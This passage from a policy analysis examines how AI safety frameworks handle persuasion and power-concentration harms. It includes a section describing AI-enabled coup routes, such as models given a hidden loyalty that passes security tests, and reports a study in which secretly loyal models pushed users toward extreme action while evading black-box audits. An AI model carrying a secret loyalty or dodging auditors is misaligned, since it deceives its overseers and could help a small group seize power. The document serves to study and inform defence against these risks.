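The $136.5 billion is more than 100 times California's limit, and a single message caused it, but it is a very poor measure of harm. Most shareholders did not sell during those minutes, so they lost nothing. If investors sold $5 billion of shares at prices 0.5% too low, for example, the sellers would have lost $25 million and the buyers would have gained the same amount.

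A transfer of money can still be a harm. Estimates of the cost of cybercrime count stolen money, even though the thief gains what the victim loses. An attacker who posted a fake image to buy shares cheaply would be doing much the same thing, and the relevant figure would then be closer to $25 million than to $136.5 billion. California's law excludes equity losses, so it would not count the fall in share prices anyway.

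Prices recovered quickly in both cases because anyone near the White House or the Pentagon could see there had been no explosion. Voters can't check a false claim about a candidate or a vote count as easily, so the loss may last much longer. Any dollar estimate of the harm from political persuasion has to account for these longer-lasting losses.

### The income lost with democracy

A manipulated election could make a country poorer if it brought in a government that damaged democratic institutions. Economists have studied how democracy affects income, though not the economic effect of manipulation. Using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20% higher income per person after 25 years than it would have had otherwise.

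The researchers adjusted for each country's earlier income because countries often become democratic after an economic slump, and some of the later growth is just recovery. They also tried two other methods, one of which used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries, and got estimates of 20% to 25%. Earlier research had been much less favourable, and a 2005 review that they quote concluded that democracy's net effect on growth was "negative or null".

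Using this result to price the loss of democracy also requires assuming that the loss would exactly reverse the gain. The data include 71 returns to non-democratic rule as well as 122 democratisations, but the headline figure describes what a country gains from democracy. An exact reversal would take income from 120 to 100, a drop of about 17%. That assumption is unsafe, since schools and roads built under a democracy don't disappear with it. The study also classes each country as either a democracy or not, so a government could intimidate judges and journalists for years without changing its country's classification.

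Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, studied a harm closer to gradual decline. They identified 51 presidents and prime ministers since 1900 as populist because they built their politics on a struggle between the people and a corrupt elite. For each leader, they combined countries without populist leaders into an artificial comparison country whose economy had grown at a similar rate beforehand. After 15 years, income per person was 10% lower in the populist-led countries than in their comparisons.

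The same researchers report in *Populists in Power* (2024) that courts, elections and the press also became less free. But they attribute part of the economic loss to tariffs, debt and inflation, so weaker democracy doesn't explain the full 10%. The loss can't simply be attributed to manipulation either, because voters can choose a populist with full knowledge of the facts. An agency that counted every populist victory as a 10% loss would be treating some lawful election results as damage, and the winning parties would reasonably object.

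Researchers can also ask people what they would give up to keep democracy, as they do to price clean air or an endangered species. A survey might offer a choice between two countries, one with free elections and one with higher incomes, and vary the difference in income until respondents no longer prefer either. The answers could measure the value people place on voting for its own sake, which growth figures don't include.

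The dollar value a survey puts on free elections depends heavily on the wording of the question. Imagine a country of 20 million people with an average income of $50,000. If each person would pay 10% of their income to keep free elections, elections are worth $100 billion a year. If each would demand an extra $25,000 a year to give them up, the figure is $500 billion. The second question can produce much larger figures because people can demand any amount, including more than they have to pay with. Some would refuse every offer, so a researcher has to leave them out or treat their loss as infinite. The survey also can't include people too young to answer or not yet born, though they would live with the result.

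### A worked conversion

The same invented country has an economy of $1 trillion a year. Suppose an AI-assisted influence operation raises the chance of a lasting 10% loss of income by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is:

$1 trillion × 10% × 0.1% = $100 million a year

Over 15 years, that is $1.5 billion.

The 0.1% must itself be estimated. For example, if the operation raises a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that candidate is ten percentage points more likely than the opponent to cause the loss, multiplying 1% by 10% gives 0.1%. Nobody can measure either number well, and the first depends on the election's likely margin as well as on the votes the operation gains.

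In the data on populist governments, the income gap grows over the 15 years, so counting the full 10% from the first year overstates the loss.

| Change to the example | Expected loss over 15 years |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion |
| The loss grows evenly and reaches 10% in year 15 | $0.8 billion |
| The loss grows evenly, and future losses count for 3% less each year | $0.6 billion |
| The operation raises the chance by 0.01 points | $0.15 billion |
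| The operation raises the chance by one point | $15 billion |

Someone who wanted the answer to be above or below $1 billion could easily choose reasonable-looking inputs to get it.

As with cyber, California's cutoff applies to the size of an actual event, not to an expected loss. If this country did lose 10% of its income for 15 years, the total would be $1.5 trillion, or $800 billion if the annual loss rose evenly to 10% over that period. Either amount is hundreds of times the cutoff.

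The harm would still not qualify under SB 53, because it would be lost income rather than property damage and would build up over years of government decisions rather than come from a single incident. The law's list of conduct also doesn't include operations directed by people.

A loss of $800 billion would, however, be large enough for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which counts economic damage from any number of incidents. Measuring harm in dollars therefore doesn't by itself exclude the worst political outcomes from that framework. OpenAI could still exclude this loss, because the framework also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the loss would be slow and perhaps reversible at a later election.

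### What makes conversion hard

Neither delay nor scattered victims is the main difficulty. An analyst can add up losses over 15 years and give less weight to later ones. Nobody would notice the example's expected loss of $5 per person a year, but estimates of cybercrime also add together millions of small losses. Delay and scattered victims keep persuasion out of SB 53 mostly because of its wording, which legislators could change.

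A harder problem is that these harms have many causes, which better wording cannot fix. In Rwanda, two careful studies of the same radio station disagree about whether it increased participation in the genocide. In Canada, the estimated death toll depends on an assumption about what people would have done if they had not held a particular belief. The Council of Canadian Academies acknowledges that little research directly attributes specific impacts to misinformation. It gives the 2022 Ottawa protests as an example of unrest that misinformation helped to cause. The protests cost the city an estimated C$36 million, but the protesters also had other grievances, and no one knows how much of that cost was due to false claims.

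Elections pose a further problem that better data would not solve. If a stolen election brought in a government that managed the economy well, incomes might rise, and the conversion would count the theft as a benefit, even though citizens had lost the power to remove that government. Deaths and dollars can measure the harm a bad government does, but not the loss of the choice itself. Researchers use surveys to try to include that loss, but the answers vary too much with the question asked to support a cutoff.

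Neither deaths nor dollars can measure all the harm from persuasion. Deaths can measure the harm from propaganda that leads to killing and misinformation that leads people to refuse treatment, and dollars can measure the harm from fraud. But neither unit measures the harm from political manipulation that changes who governs without causing violence or economic decline, which is the kind of harm that worries people most about AI and elections.

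### Whether to convert anyway

There are good reasons not to put a dollar figure on persuasion harm. A figure such as $1.5 billion looks much more certain than it is, and readers tend to remember the number and forget the assumptions. A price would also let a company argue that its chatbot's economic benefits outweigh a slightly higher chance of a corrupted election, as though the people who gained could compensate everyone who lost a fair vote. Whoever sets the price has to judge which election results are harmful.

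Refusing to convert persuasion harm also has a drawback, because an unconverted harm counts as zero under a rule that counts only deaths and dollars. Estimates of biological harm don't have to meet such a high standard of proof. Righetti's estimate for an engineered epidemic had a very wide range and rested on a scenario that has never occurred. It would be inconsistent to accept that estimate as useful and reject one for propaganda only because it is rough.

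A rough estimate of deaths is enough for some decisions. During the Rwandan genocide, the commander of the United Nations force asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. If the station caused 50,000 deaths, jamming would have cost $80 per life saved if it had prevented them all, and $8,000 if it had prevented only 500. Researchers disagree about the station's effect, but that hardly matters to whether $4 million was too much to spend.

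This supports converting persuasion harm into deaths where there is a plausible path to violence or disease, and publishing the full range of estimates with their assumptions. The case for converting a stolen election into dollars is much weaker, because the result depends on guesses about who would have won and what the winner would have done. An estimate of lost income can show that the stakes are large, but developers shouldn't use it to decide whether to test for political manipulation. A separate scale could measure political harm without giving it a dollar value.

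## Power concentration, which can happen without deaths or damage

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over a state or society, and others can no longer check that control. The main account of how AI could cause it is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought.

They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep ministries running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI could do their work, the general would no longer need their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

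- A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI company gives its systems a hidden loyalty. The systems pass security tests, enter military service and later act for the company head.
- A few executives or officials keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, hacking, weapons design and persuasion to gain power until they can take over.

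*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use internally, gives an example of the last route. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually turn it to their own purposes. A test before public release could come too late to prevent this.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forum writer nonplus (2026), estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely one person's gut estimates and, unlike Righetti's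 estimate for an engineered epidemic, were not checked by reviewers.

### Why the units fail here

Death counts can measure some of the harm from persuasion, such as killings that follow a propaganda broadcast. They are a worse measure of a takeover, because most deaths in a coup come from resistance. A group whose AI makes resistance hopeless, or keeps anyone from noticing the takeover in time to stop it, may not have to kill anybody.

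Counting harm in dollars has a similar problem, because wealth that changes hands isn't destroyed. If a small group gains control of companies worth $500 billion and the factories keep running, there is no damage to count. A court might treat confiscation as a loss of property under California's SB 53. It would be much less likely to do so if the group bought the companies, or if a friendly government steered contracts to them.

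Power may also become concentrated without a distinct incident, and an investigator would then struggle to name the day on which the harm occurred. Rose Hadshar described one such future in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, and people vote for whoever offers them the best handouts. Few object because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

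A takeover could still lead to deaths, since repressive governments often kill people. But those deaths might come years later, and the people responsible would control the records. The deaths, like any income the country lost along with its democracy, would result from many later decisions rather than from the takeover itself.

### A quiet coup and a failed violent one

Two coups that predate current AI show how badly a casualty cutoff ranks these events. In July 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow the government and failed within a day. In May 2014, Thailand's army took power and suspended most of the constitution.

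| | Turkey, 2016 | Thailand, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Failed | Succeeded |
| Deaths during the attempt | More than 240 | None reported |
| Above a cutoff of 50 deaths? | Yes | No |
| What the plotters controlled a year later | Nothing | The government and the legislature |
| Time until the next general election | Not affected | Almost five years |

A failed coup that kills enough people counts as a catastrophe under the cutoff, but a successful coup that kills nobody does not. The cutoff could even make a dangerous model look beneficial. Suppose plotters attempt ten coups, each failure kills 100 people and each success kills nobody. Without AI, two succeed and eight fail, so 800 people die. With a model that makes the plotters more competent, eight succeed and two fail, so only 200 people die even though there are four times as many takeovers.

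Turkey also shows that a failed coup can concentrate power in the government it was meant to remove, an effect the death toll doesn't measure. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees under emergency decrees, and in 2017 voters narrowly approved a stronger presidency.

### What evaluators could count instead

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* divides the most serious cases into three parts, each of which needs its own measure: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

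**Acquisition.** Control of computing power is the easiest to measure. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia held 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Competition authorities often summarise such shares with an index, the sum of their squares. If the three cloud companies had 22% each and many tiny firms had the rest, the index would be about 3 × 22² = 1,452. US guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If one company held all 66%, the index would be about 4,356. But the index wouldn't change if a single executive gained sole control of one company's models, which is closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear.

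Shares of the economy are another possible measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. But a company whose AI was far enough ahead could become dangerous long before it earned much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability. Outsiders could track how many months ahead a company is, but only if companies disclosed what their unreleased models can do.

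A government could measure the concentration of armed force by counting how many of its weapons depend on a single developer's model. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and the count would also show whether the government had followed that advice.

One simple measure of whether AI is removing checks on power would be the number of people who could stop an order by refusing it. If an operation needs 5,000 soldiers and fails when a tenth of them refuse, any 500 can stop it. If three operators can do the same job with AI-controlled drones, only three people can refuse. Auditors could estimate this number from chains of command and access records before anyone attempts a coup, whereas expert ratings of the centralisation of power usually describe a country after it has changed.

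Reversibility probably matters most and is the hardest part to measure, because nobody knows whether a change can be reversed until someone tries. Stead and Hobbs look at how rulers have lost power in the past. Their allies deserted them, they depended on workers and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate, stronger rivals challenged them, or they died. AI could weaken all of these checks. Loyal systems could replace allies and workers, a growing lead in AI could keep rivals from catching up, and values built into AI systems could outlast the ruler who chose them. An assessor could ask which of these checks remain.

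*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone claiming either also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The chip figures don't meet that standard. Nvidia has great market power, but it depends on TSMC to make its chips, and governments restrict where it can sell them.

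### What current policies require

Power concentration isn't on SB 53's list of conduct or among the risk categories in OpenAI's two frameworks, but companies address it in the principles they write for their models' behaviour. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's that its models should not erode civic participation. These principles cover what a model should refuse, but they don't set a capability threshold.

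The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, goes further. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* includes "risks from concentration of power" among the examples developers should draw on when they list the risks a model might pose. Developers then consider, among other things, whether each harm would be hard to reverse and whether a few people could cause it. Both descriptions fit a takeover well. To count, a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, but the chapter sets no minimum number of deaths or euros and allows qualitative estimates of severity.

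However, power concentration isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control). A company can consider it, decide that its model poses no such risk, and stop there. If the company does identify the risk, it can use another standard where measurable capability levels would be unsuitable, which it can't do for the four required risks. Loss of control includes "power-seeking behaviour" by a model, so developers must assess whether an AI might seize power for itself. They have much more discretion in how they treat the risk that a person might use an AI to seize power.

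The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, covers risks that "arise at the frontier" of general-purpose AI, including those that are still uncertain but could be severe. Its scope has no minimum death toll or dollar loss that would exclude a bloodless takeover.

### Would a model help someone take power?

Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings from office politics to government, and sent them to 24 models from American and Chinese developers. An automated judge decided whether each reply was a refusal.

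The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. When the user would take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the target was an individual to 41.3% if it was a society.

The models gave at least some help with almost six in ten requests to take power from a society. The requests mentioned no harmful or illegal means, and some were set in fiction, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Models should help with legitimate attempts to take power, such as an opposition party's election campaign, and nobody has established what the right refusal rate is.

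More worryingly, the researchers detected no difference in refusals between newcomers, established figures and people who were already dominant within any of the three kinds of request. Refusals rose modestly with the user's power when the researchers pooled all three kinds. A dominant user is closer to escaping every check, so a model that guarded against power concentration should respond quite differently to one.

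The test also covers only the first reply, with the models' reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, refusals were less common with reasoning on, so these figures may understate how much help ordinary users get.

A model that refuses too much could also help a takeover, because people who wanted to resist would get no help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measures how often models help users evade rules, including rules made by an illegitimate authority. For those rules, xAI's Grok-4 helped 70.3% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 53.9% and the base version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 7.0%. Grok-4 also helped in a third of the control cases, so part of its high score may reflect a general willingness to break rules. A developer would need to test both whether a model refuses to help with a takeover and whether it helps people resist one, since a model could do well on the first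 test by refusing almost everything and on the second by refusing almost nothing.

### Testing for hidden loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing it. A tester who asks such a model to help with a coup might not detect the loyalty, because the model could refuse everyone except those it serves.

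In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) created models with a secret loyalty to one politician to see whether auditors could find it. The models encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit the politician in about 70% of conversations that met certain conditions, and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

The auditors could question the models but not inspect their internal workings or training data. The researchers tried five sets of prepared questions and varied how much the auditors knew. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model served, they detected nothing in any of 3,150 responses, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others. An automated auditor that held whole conversations did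 no better when it wasn't told the politician's name.

Checking the training data worked much better, though it was less precise when harmful examples made up a smaller share of the data. The models were small by current standards, and the loyalty was narrow, which might make it easier to hide than a general bias towards someone. Still, the result is a serious problem for outside evaluators, who usually see only the finished model. The developer has the training data, but its own leaders may have installed the loyalty.

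### Constitutional law or model testing?

One objection is that none of this is a job for AI evaluators. Constitutions determine who commands the army, and competition authorities can block mergers. Testing a model won't reveal whether an executive is planning a coup. Refusal tests are especially weak here, because someone who controls a model's training can make a version that doesn't refuse. If nonplus is right that governments can usually stop a company acting alone, that is a reason to rely on governments.

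Testing can't replace the law, as the objection says, but the law depends on people to enforce it, and AI might replace those people. A court can order a president to leave office, but officials and soldiers have to carry out the order. Hidden loyalties are also hard to regulate without tests, because a regulator can't act on a loyalty until somebody finds it. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties a company documents openly, while secret ones are designed to escape both. They cite a deployed model that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

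It is less clear who should do the testing. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to look for models that favour an AI company or a foreign power, but no such incentive to look for models that favour the executive itself. Yet it argues that every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models is part of the executive branch.

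Companies have the same conflict of interest. In September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

In one of the two routes to concentrated power that nonplus considers most likely, a democratic head of government works with a leading AI company. The government's testers and the company's auditors would then both answer to people they ought to be investigating. To guard against that, some evaluators would have to report to a legislature or a court and have access to the training data as well as the finished model.

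## Which frameworks include persuasion and which leave it out

Nearly every major safety framework covers biological weapons and most cover cyberattacks, but they cover persuasion much less consistently. Google DeepMind tests its models against a threshold for harmful manipulation, OpenAI removed its persuasion thresholds, and Anthropic's policy has never had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, but these three companies make the strongest models, so their choices matter most.

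### OpenAI's persuasion levels of 2023

OpenAI's 2023 framework defined catastrophe in deaths and dollars but still tracked persuasion as one of its four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasion up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort, so OpenAI graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

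| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | Effect OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
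| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The definitions of these levels don't include deaths or dollars. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, so a High rating for persuasion could in principle have blocked a release.

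Today's models are clearly at Medium or above. In the comparison with paid persuaders, they moved opinion by about 13 points, while ordinary people moved it by 4.7. Nobody can say whether the models have reached High, because the framework doesn't define a "country-wide change agent" and no experiment could recruit a sample of them. The models also beat elite debaters, but debaters in a chat window are a poor proxy for national leaders, who have followers and airtime.

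### The five criteria of 2025, applied to persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI began to require that a tracked risk be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." The announcement lists where the company would deal with these risks instead, but doesn't specify which criteria they fail.

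Persuasion has a plausible causal path to severe harm if evaluators judge it as loosely as they judge other risks. False beliefs about COVID-19 may have caused about 2,800 deaths in Canada, and hate radio in Rwanda may have caused many more. Nobody has shown that AI would add deaths on that scale through either persuasion or engineered pandemics.

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion calls for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, which persuasion tests do poorly. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, but the petition study found no correlation between that shift and how far the conversation moved people to act. The effect on an election also depends on the campaign's reach and the margin of victory, which no test of a model covers.

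Tests for biology and cyber are imperfect too. A cyber range gives every model its initial access, and evaluators can't stage a pandemic. OpenAI also published persuasion findings under the old framework for models from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, so it had some working method. Persuasion is harder to measure than the tracked risks, but not by enough to decide on that basis alone whether to include it in a framework.

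The "severe" criterion requires only one plausible threat model that reaches thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A manipulated election could lead to losses on that scale, as in the invented example of a country that lost $800 billion over 15 years. Most influence operations would fall far short of this, as most cyberattacks do.

OpenAI counts a risk as **net new** if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the same outcome at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker and for the same cost. Part of the harm behind its High cyber threshold is a greater volume of existing attacks. By the same reasoning, persuasion qualifies if AI makes it much cheaper, even though propaganda is ancient. At about five cents per conversation, a campaign could now hold a million conversations for $50,000 in computing. But it would still have to find a million people willing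 to talk, and AI hasn't made finding them much cheaper.

One of OpenAI's criteria, which draw partly on a framework published by Meta, is that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered this the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out. That seems too strong, because persuasion also does poorly on measurability. But this criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because courts can annul a manipulated election, as Romania's did, and voters can remove a bad government.

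thezvi's reply is that persuasion could prevent its own remedy, because people who have been persuaded won't want to undo the result. A model at the old Critical level might even convince its overseers that it wasn't at that level. This goes far beyond any measured effect. In the longest follow-up, only 14% of the AI's effect on opinion remained after five to ten months. However, OpenAI accepted a "potentially irremediable" risk as a reason to track AI self-improvement, and a ruler who wins by manipulation and then abolishes elections would be potentially irremediable too.

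Persuasion arguably meets three of the criteria but is weaker on measurability and irremediability. Neither weakness explains why OpenAI removed it completely. The document that removed it also created a lower tier, Research Categories, partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks there, along with long-range autonomy. Persuasion fits that description well, but OpenAI left it out of both tiers.

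Parts of the old persuasion category, which in 2023 included tests of deception and social engineering, survive under other names. The 2025 framework mentions social engineering as a skill an autonomous model might need for a cyberattack, and deception as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI therefore still watches for manipulation that targets a password or a safety system, but it has dropped the part of the category that concerns voters.

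### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

OpenAI mainly argued that other measures suit persuasion better. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. It investigates misuse after release. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for recording where images and videos come from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

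Investigations after release make sense for influence operations, because the harm depends on accounts and audiences that don't exist when a developer tests the model. OpenAI has exposed 30 such operations. But investigators see an operation only once it is under way, and a developer can't monitor a model that people have downloaded. Records of where a recording came from help against fakes but do little about persuasive conversations. In the experiments about candidates, participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences.

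*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions from outside the company, including a defense of the change by an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, and pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. That last point is a good one, because nobody has a legitimate use for help with a pandemic weapon, while the ability to change minds can also do good. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

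Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children and people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. This is really an objection to the high cutoff, because harm to individual children would rarely add up to thousands of deaths. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

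Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. Later evidence supports her concern, since most of the experiments in which AI beat skilled human persuaders came after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025. Its models could then no longer be rated High for persuasion, though there is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid that rating.

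thezvi accepted that society should deal with ordinary persuasion but not that it could deal with the higher levels. No public education campaign would protect people from a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. This is persuasive as an argument for keeping a Critical threshold, even if today's models are far from it. OpenAI's cyber threshold also described an ability that no model had at the time, and Astra reached it within 17 months.

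### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities. The changes it describes are closer monitoring, more alignment training and stronger isolation of the systems on which it trains and tests models. OpenAI wants to reduce deception, among other behaviours, but its concern is models that mislead the people supervising them. The post doesn't mention persuasion of the public.

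OpenAI still used the April 2025 framework when it designated Astra as Critical in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is organised around containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them and preventing misuse after release.

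OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026, so its current one still excludes persuasion. The two events behind the rewrite both involved hacking, so they give OpenAI little reason to reconsider.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google added a category for persuasion in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its own. The first two versions, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates to May 2024 and February 2025, had no such category.

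In Google DeepMind (2025), a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" over the course of interactions with it. This would have to happen in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified and cause additional expected harm at "severe scale".

Google attaches no number of deaths or dollars to "severe scale", so a stolen election could count without anyone converting it into money. But outsiders can't check a decision that a model falls short of that threshold. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the expected harm from political persuasion, so in practice Google's staff have to judge whether a measured change in opinion is large enough to matter.

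The requirement for a change in both beliefs and behaviour could also matter. In DeepMind's own experiments on public policy, people who talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to donate. It is unclear whether that counts as a substantial change in behaviour.

A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed a new set of manipulation tests, some with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). DeepMind's study of 10,101 people fits that description. It covered public policy, finance and health, which may be what Google means by high-stakes contexts.

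Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess a new frontier model against every threshold before its first external release. They also set an "alert threshold", meant to warn them if the model might reach the actual threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response.

Google put this into practice with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation that covers threat models, an assessment against the threshold and testing by outsiders. The assessment takes up about 11 pages, compared with about five for weapons and two for cyber. Page counts are a crude measure, but manipulation clearly gets serious attention in the report. The chapter on safeguards against misuse, however, covers only cyber and weapons,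 possibly because a model that reaches no threshold needs no extra safeguards under Google's rules.

Google still guards less against manipulation than against biological risks. In April 2026 it introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment, but not yet cyber or manipulation. A model that made moderately harmful manipulation much easier could therefore pass without reaching any threshold.

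The other weakness is in how Google decides whether a risk is acceptable once a model has reached a misuse threshold. Google may take into account what rival models can do, and if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, it considers the extra risk from its own release to be low. This applies to weapons and cyber too, but it matters more for manipulation because OpenAI and Anthropic have no persuasion thresholds that would require safeguards, and this could give Google a reason to require less itself.

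### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned highly persuasive models as a potential risk in 2024 and 2025, but the company said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. This reason is close to the anonymous researcher's argument and more specific than OpenAI's explanation.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped cyber, where people count harm in dollars, from the policy. Of the domains compared earlier, that left only biology, where they count harm in deaths. Yet the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated later that year covered cyberattacks but, like the policy, left out persuasion.

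A company can still study a risk that its policy omits. Anthropic exposed a commercial influence service in 2025, and OpenAI says it continues to research how persuasive its models are. But the omission leaves the public without an advance commitment about what the company will do if a test goes badly.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it, so they must assess manipulation even where their own policies leave persuasion out. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some Members of the European Parliament thought a draft of the Code was too weak because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

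OpenAI has two frameworks with different coverage because of the Code. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal compliance, includes harmful manipulation and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Yet very few influence operations would reach the figures in that framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI seems to have combined California's numbers with Europe's list of risks without reconciling them.

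OpenAI's framework also treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It describes three tiers of capability for cyber, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it suggests only that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This seems inconsistent with the Code, which expects measurable tiers for all four required risks. The published document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given regulators more detail. Still, a company can apparently list persuasion in a framework without committing to test for it before release.

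### Frameworks from China and the United States

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It includes persuasion and manipulation among its main risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and several forms of loss of control. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk.

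When the laboratory tested leading models that month, most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and none crossed the one for cyber offence. Those models are now old, and current models would have very different cyber results. But the tests show that evaluators can set a second, lower threshold for persuasion, which Google has not yet done.

The November 2026 US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* has hazard levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for persuasion. California's SB 53 covers much the same domains.

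| Framework | How it describes severe harm | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control or AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
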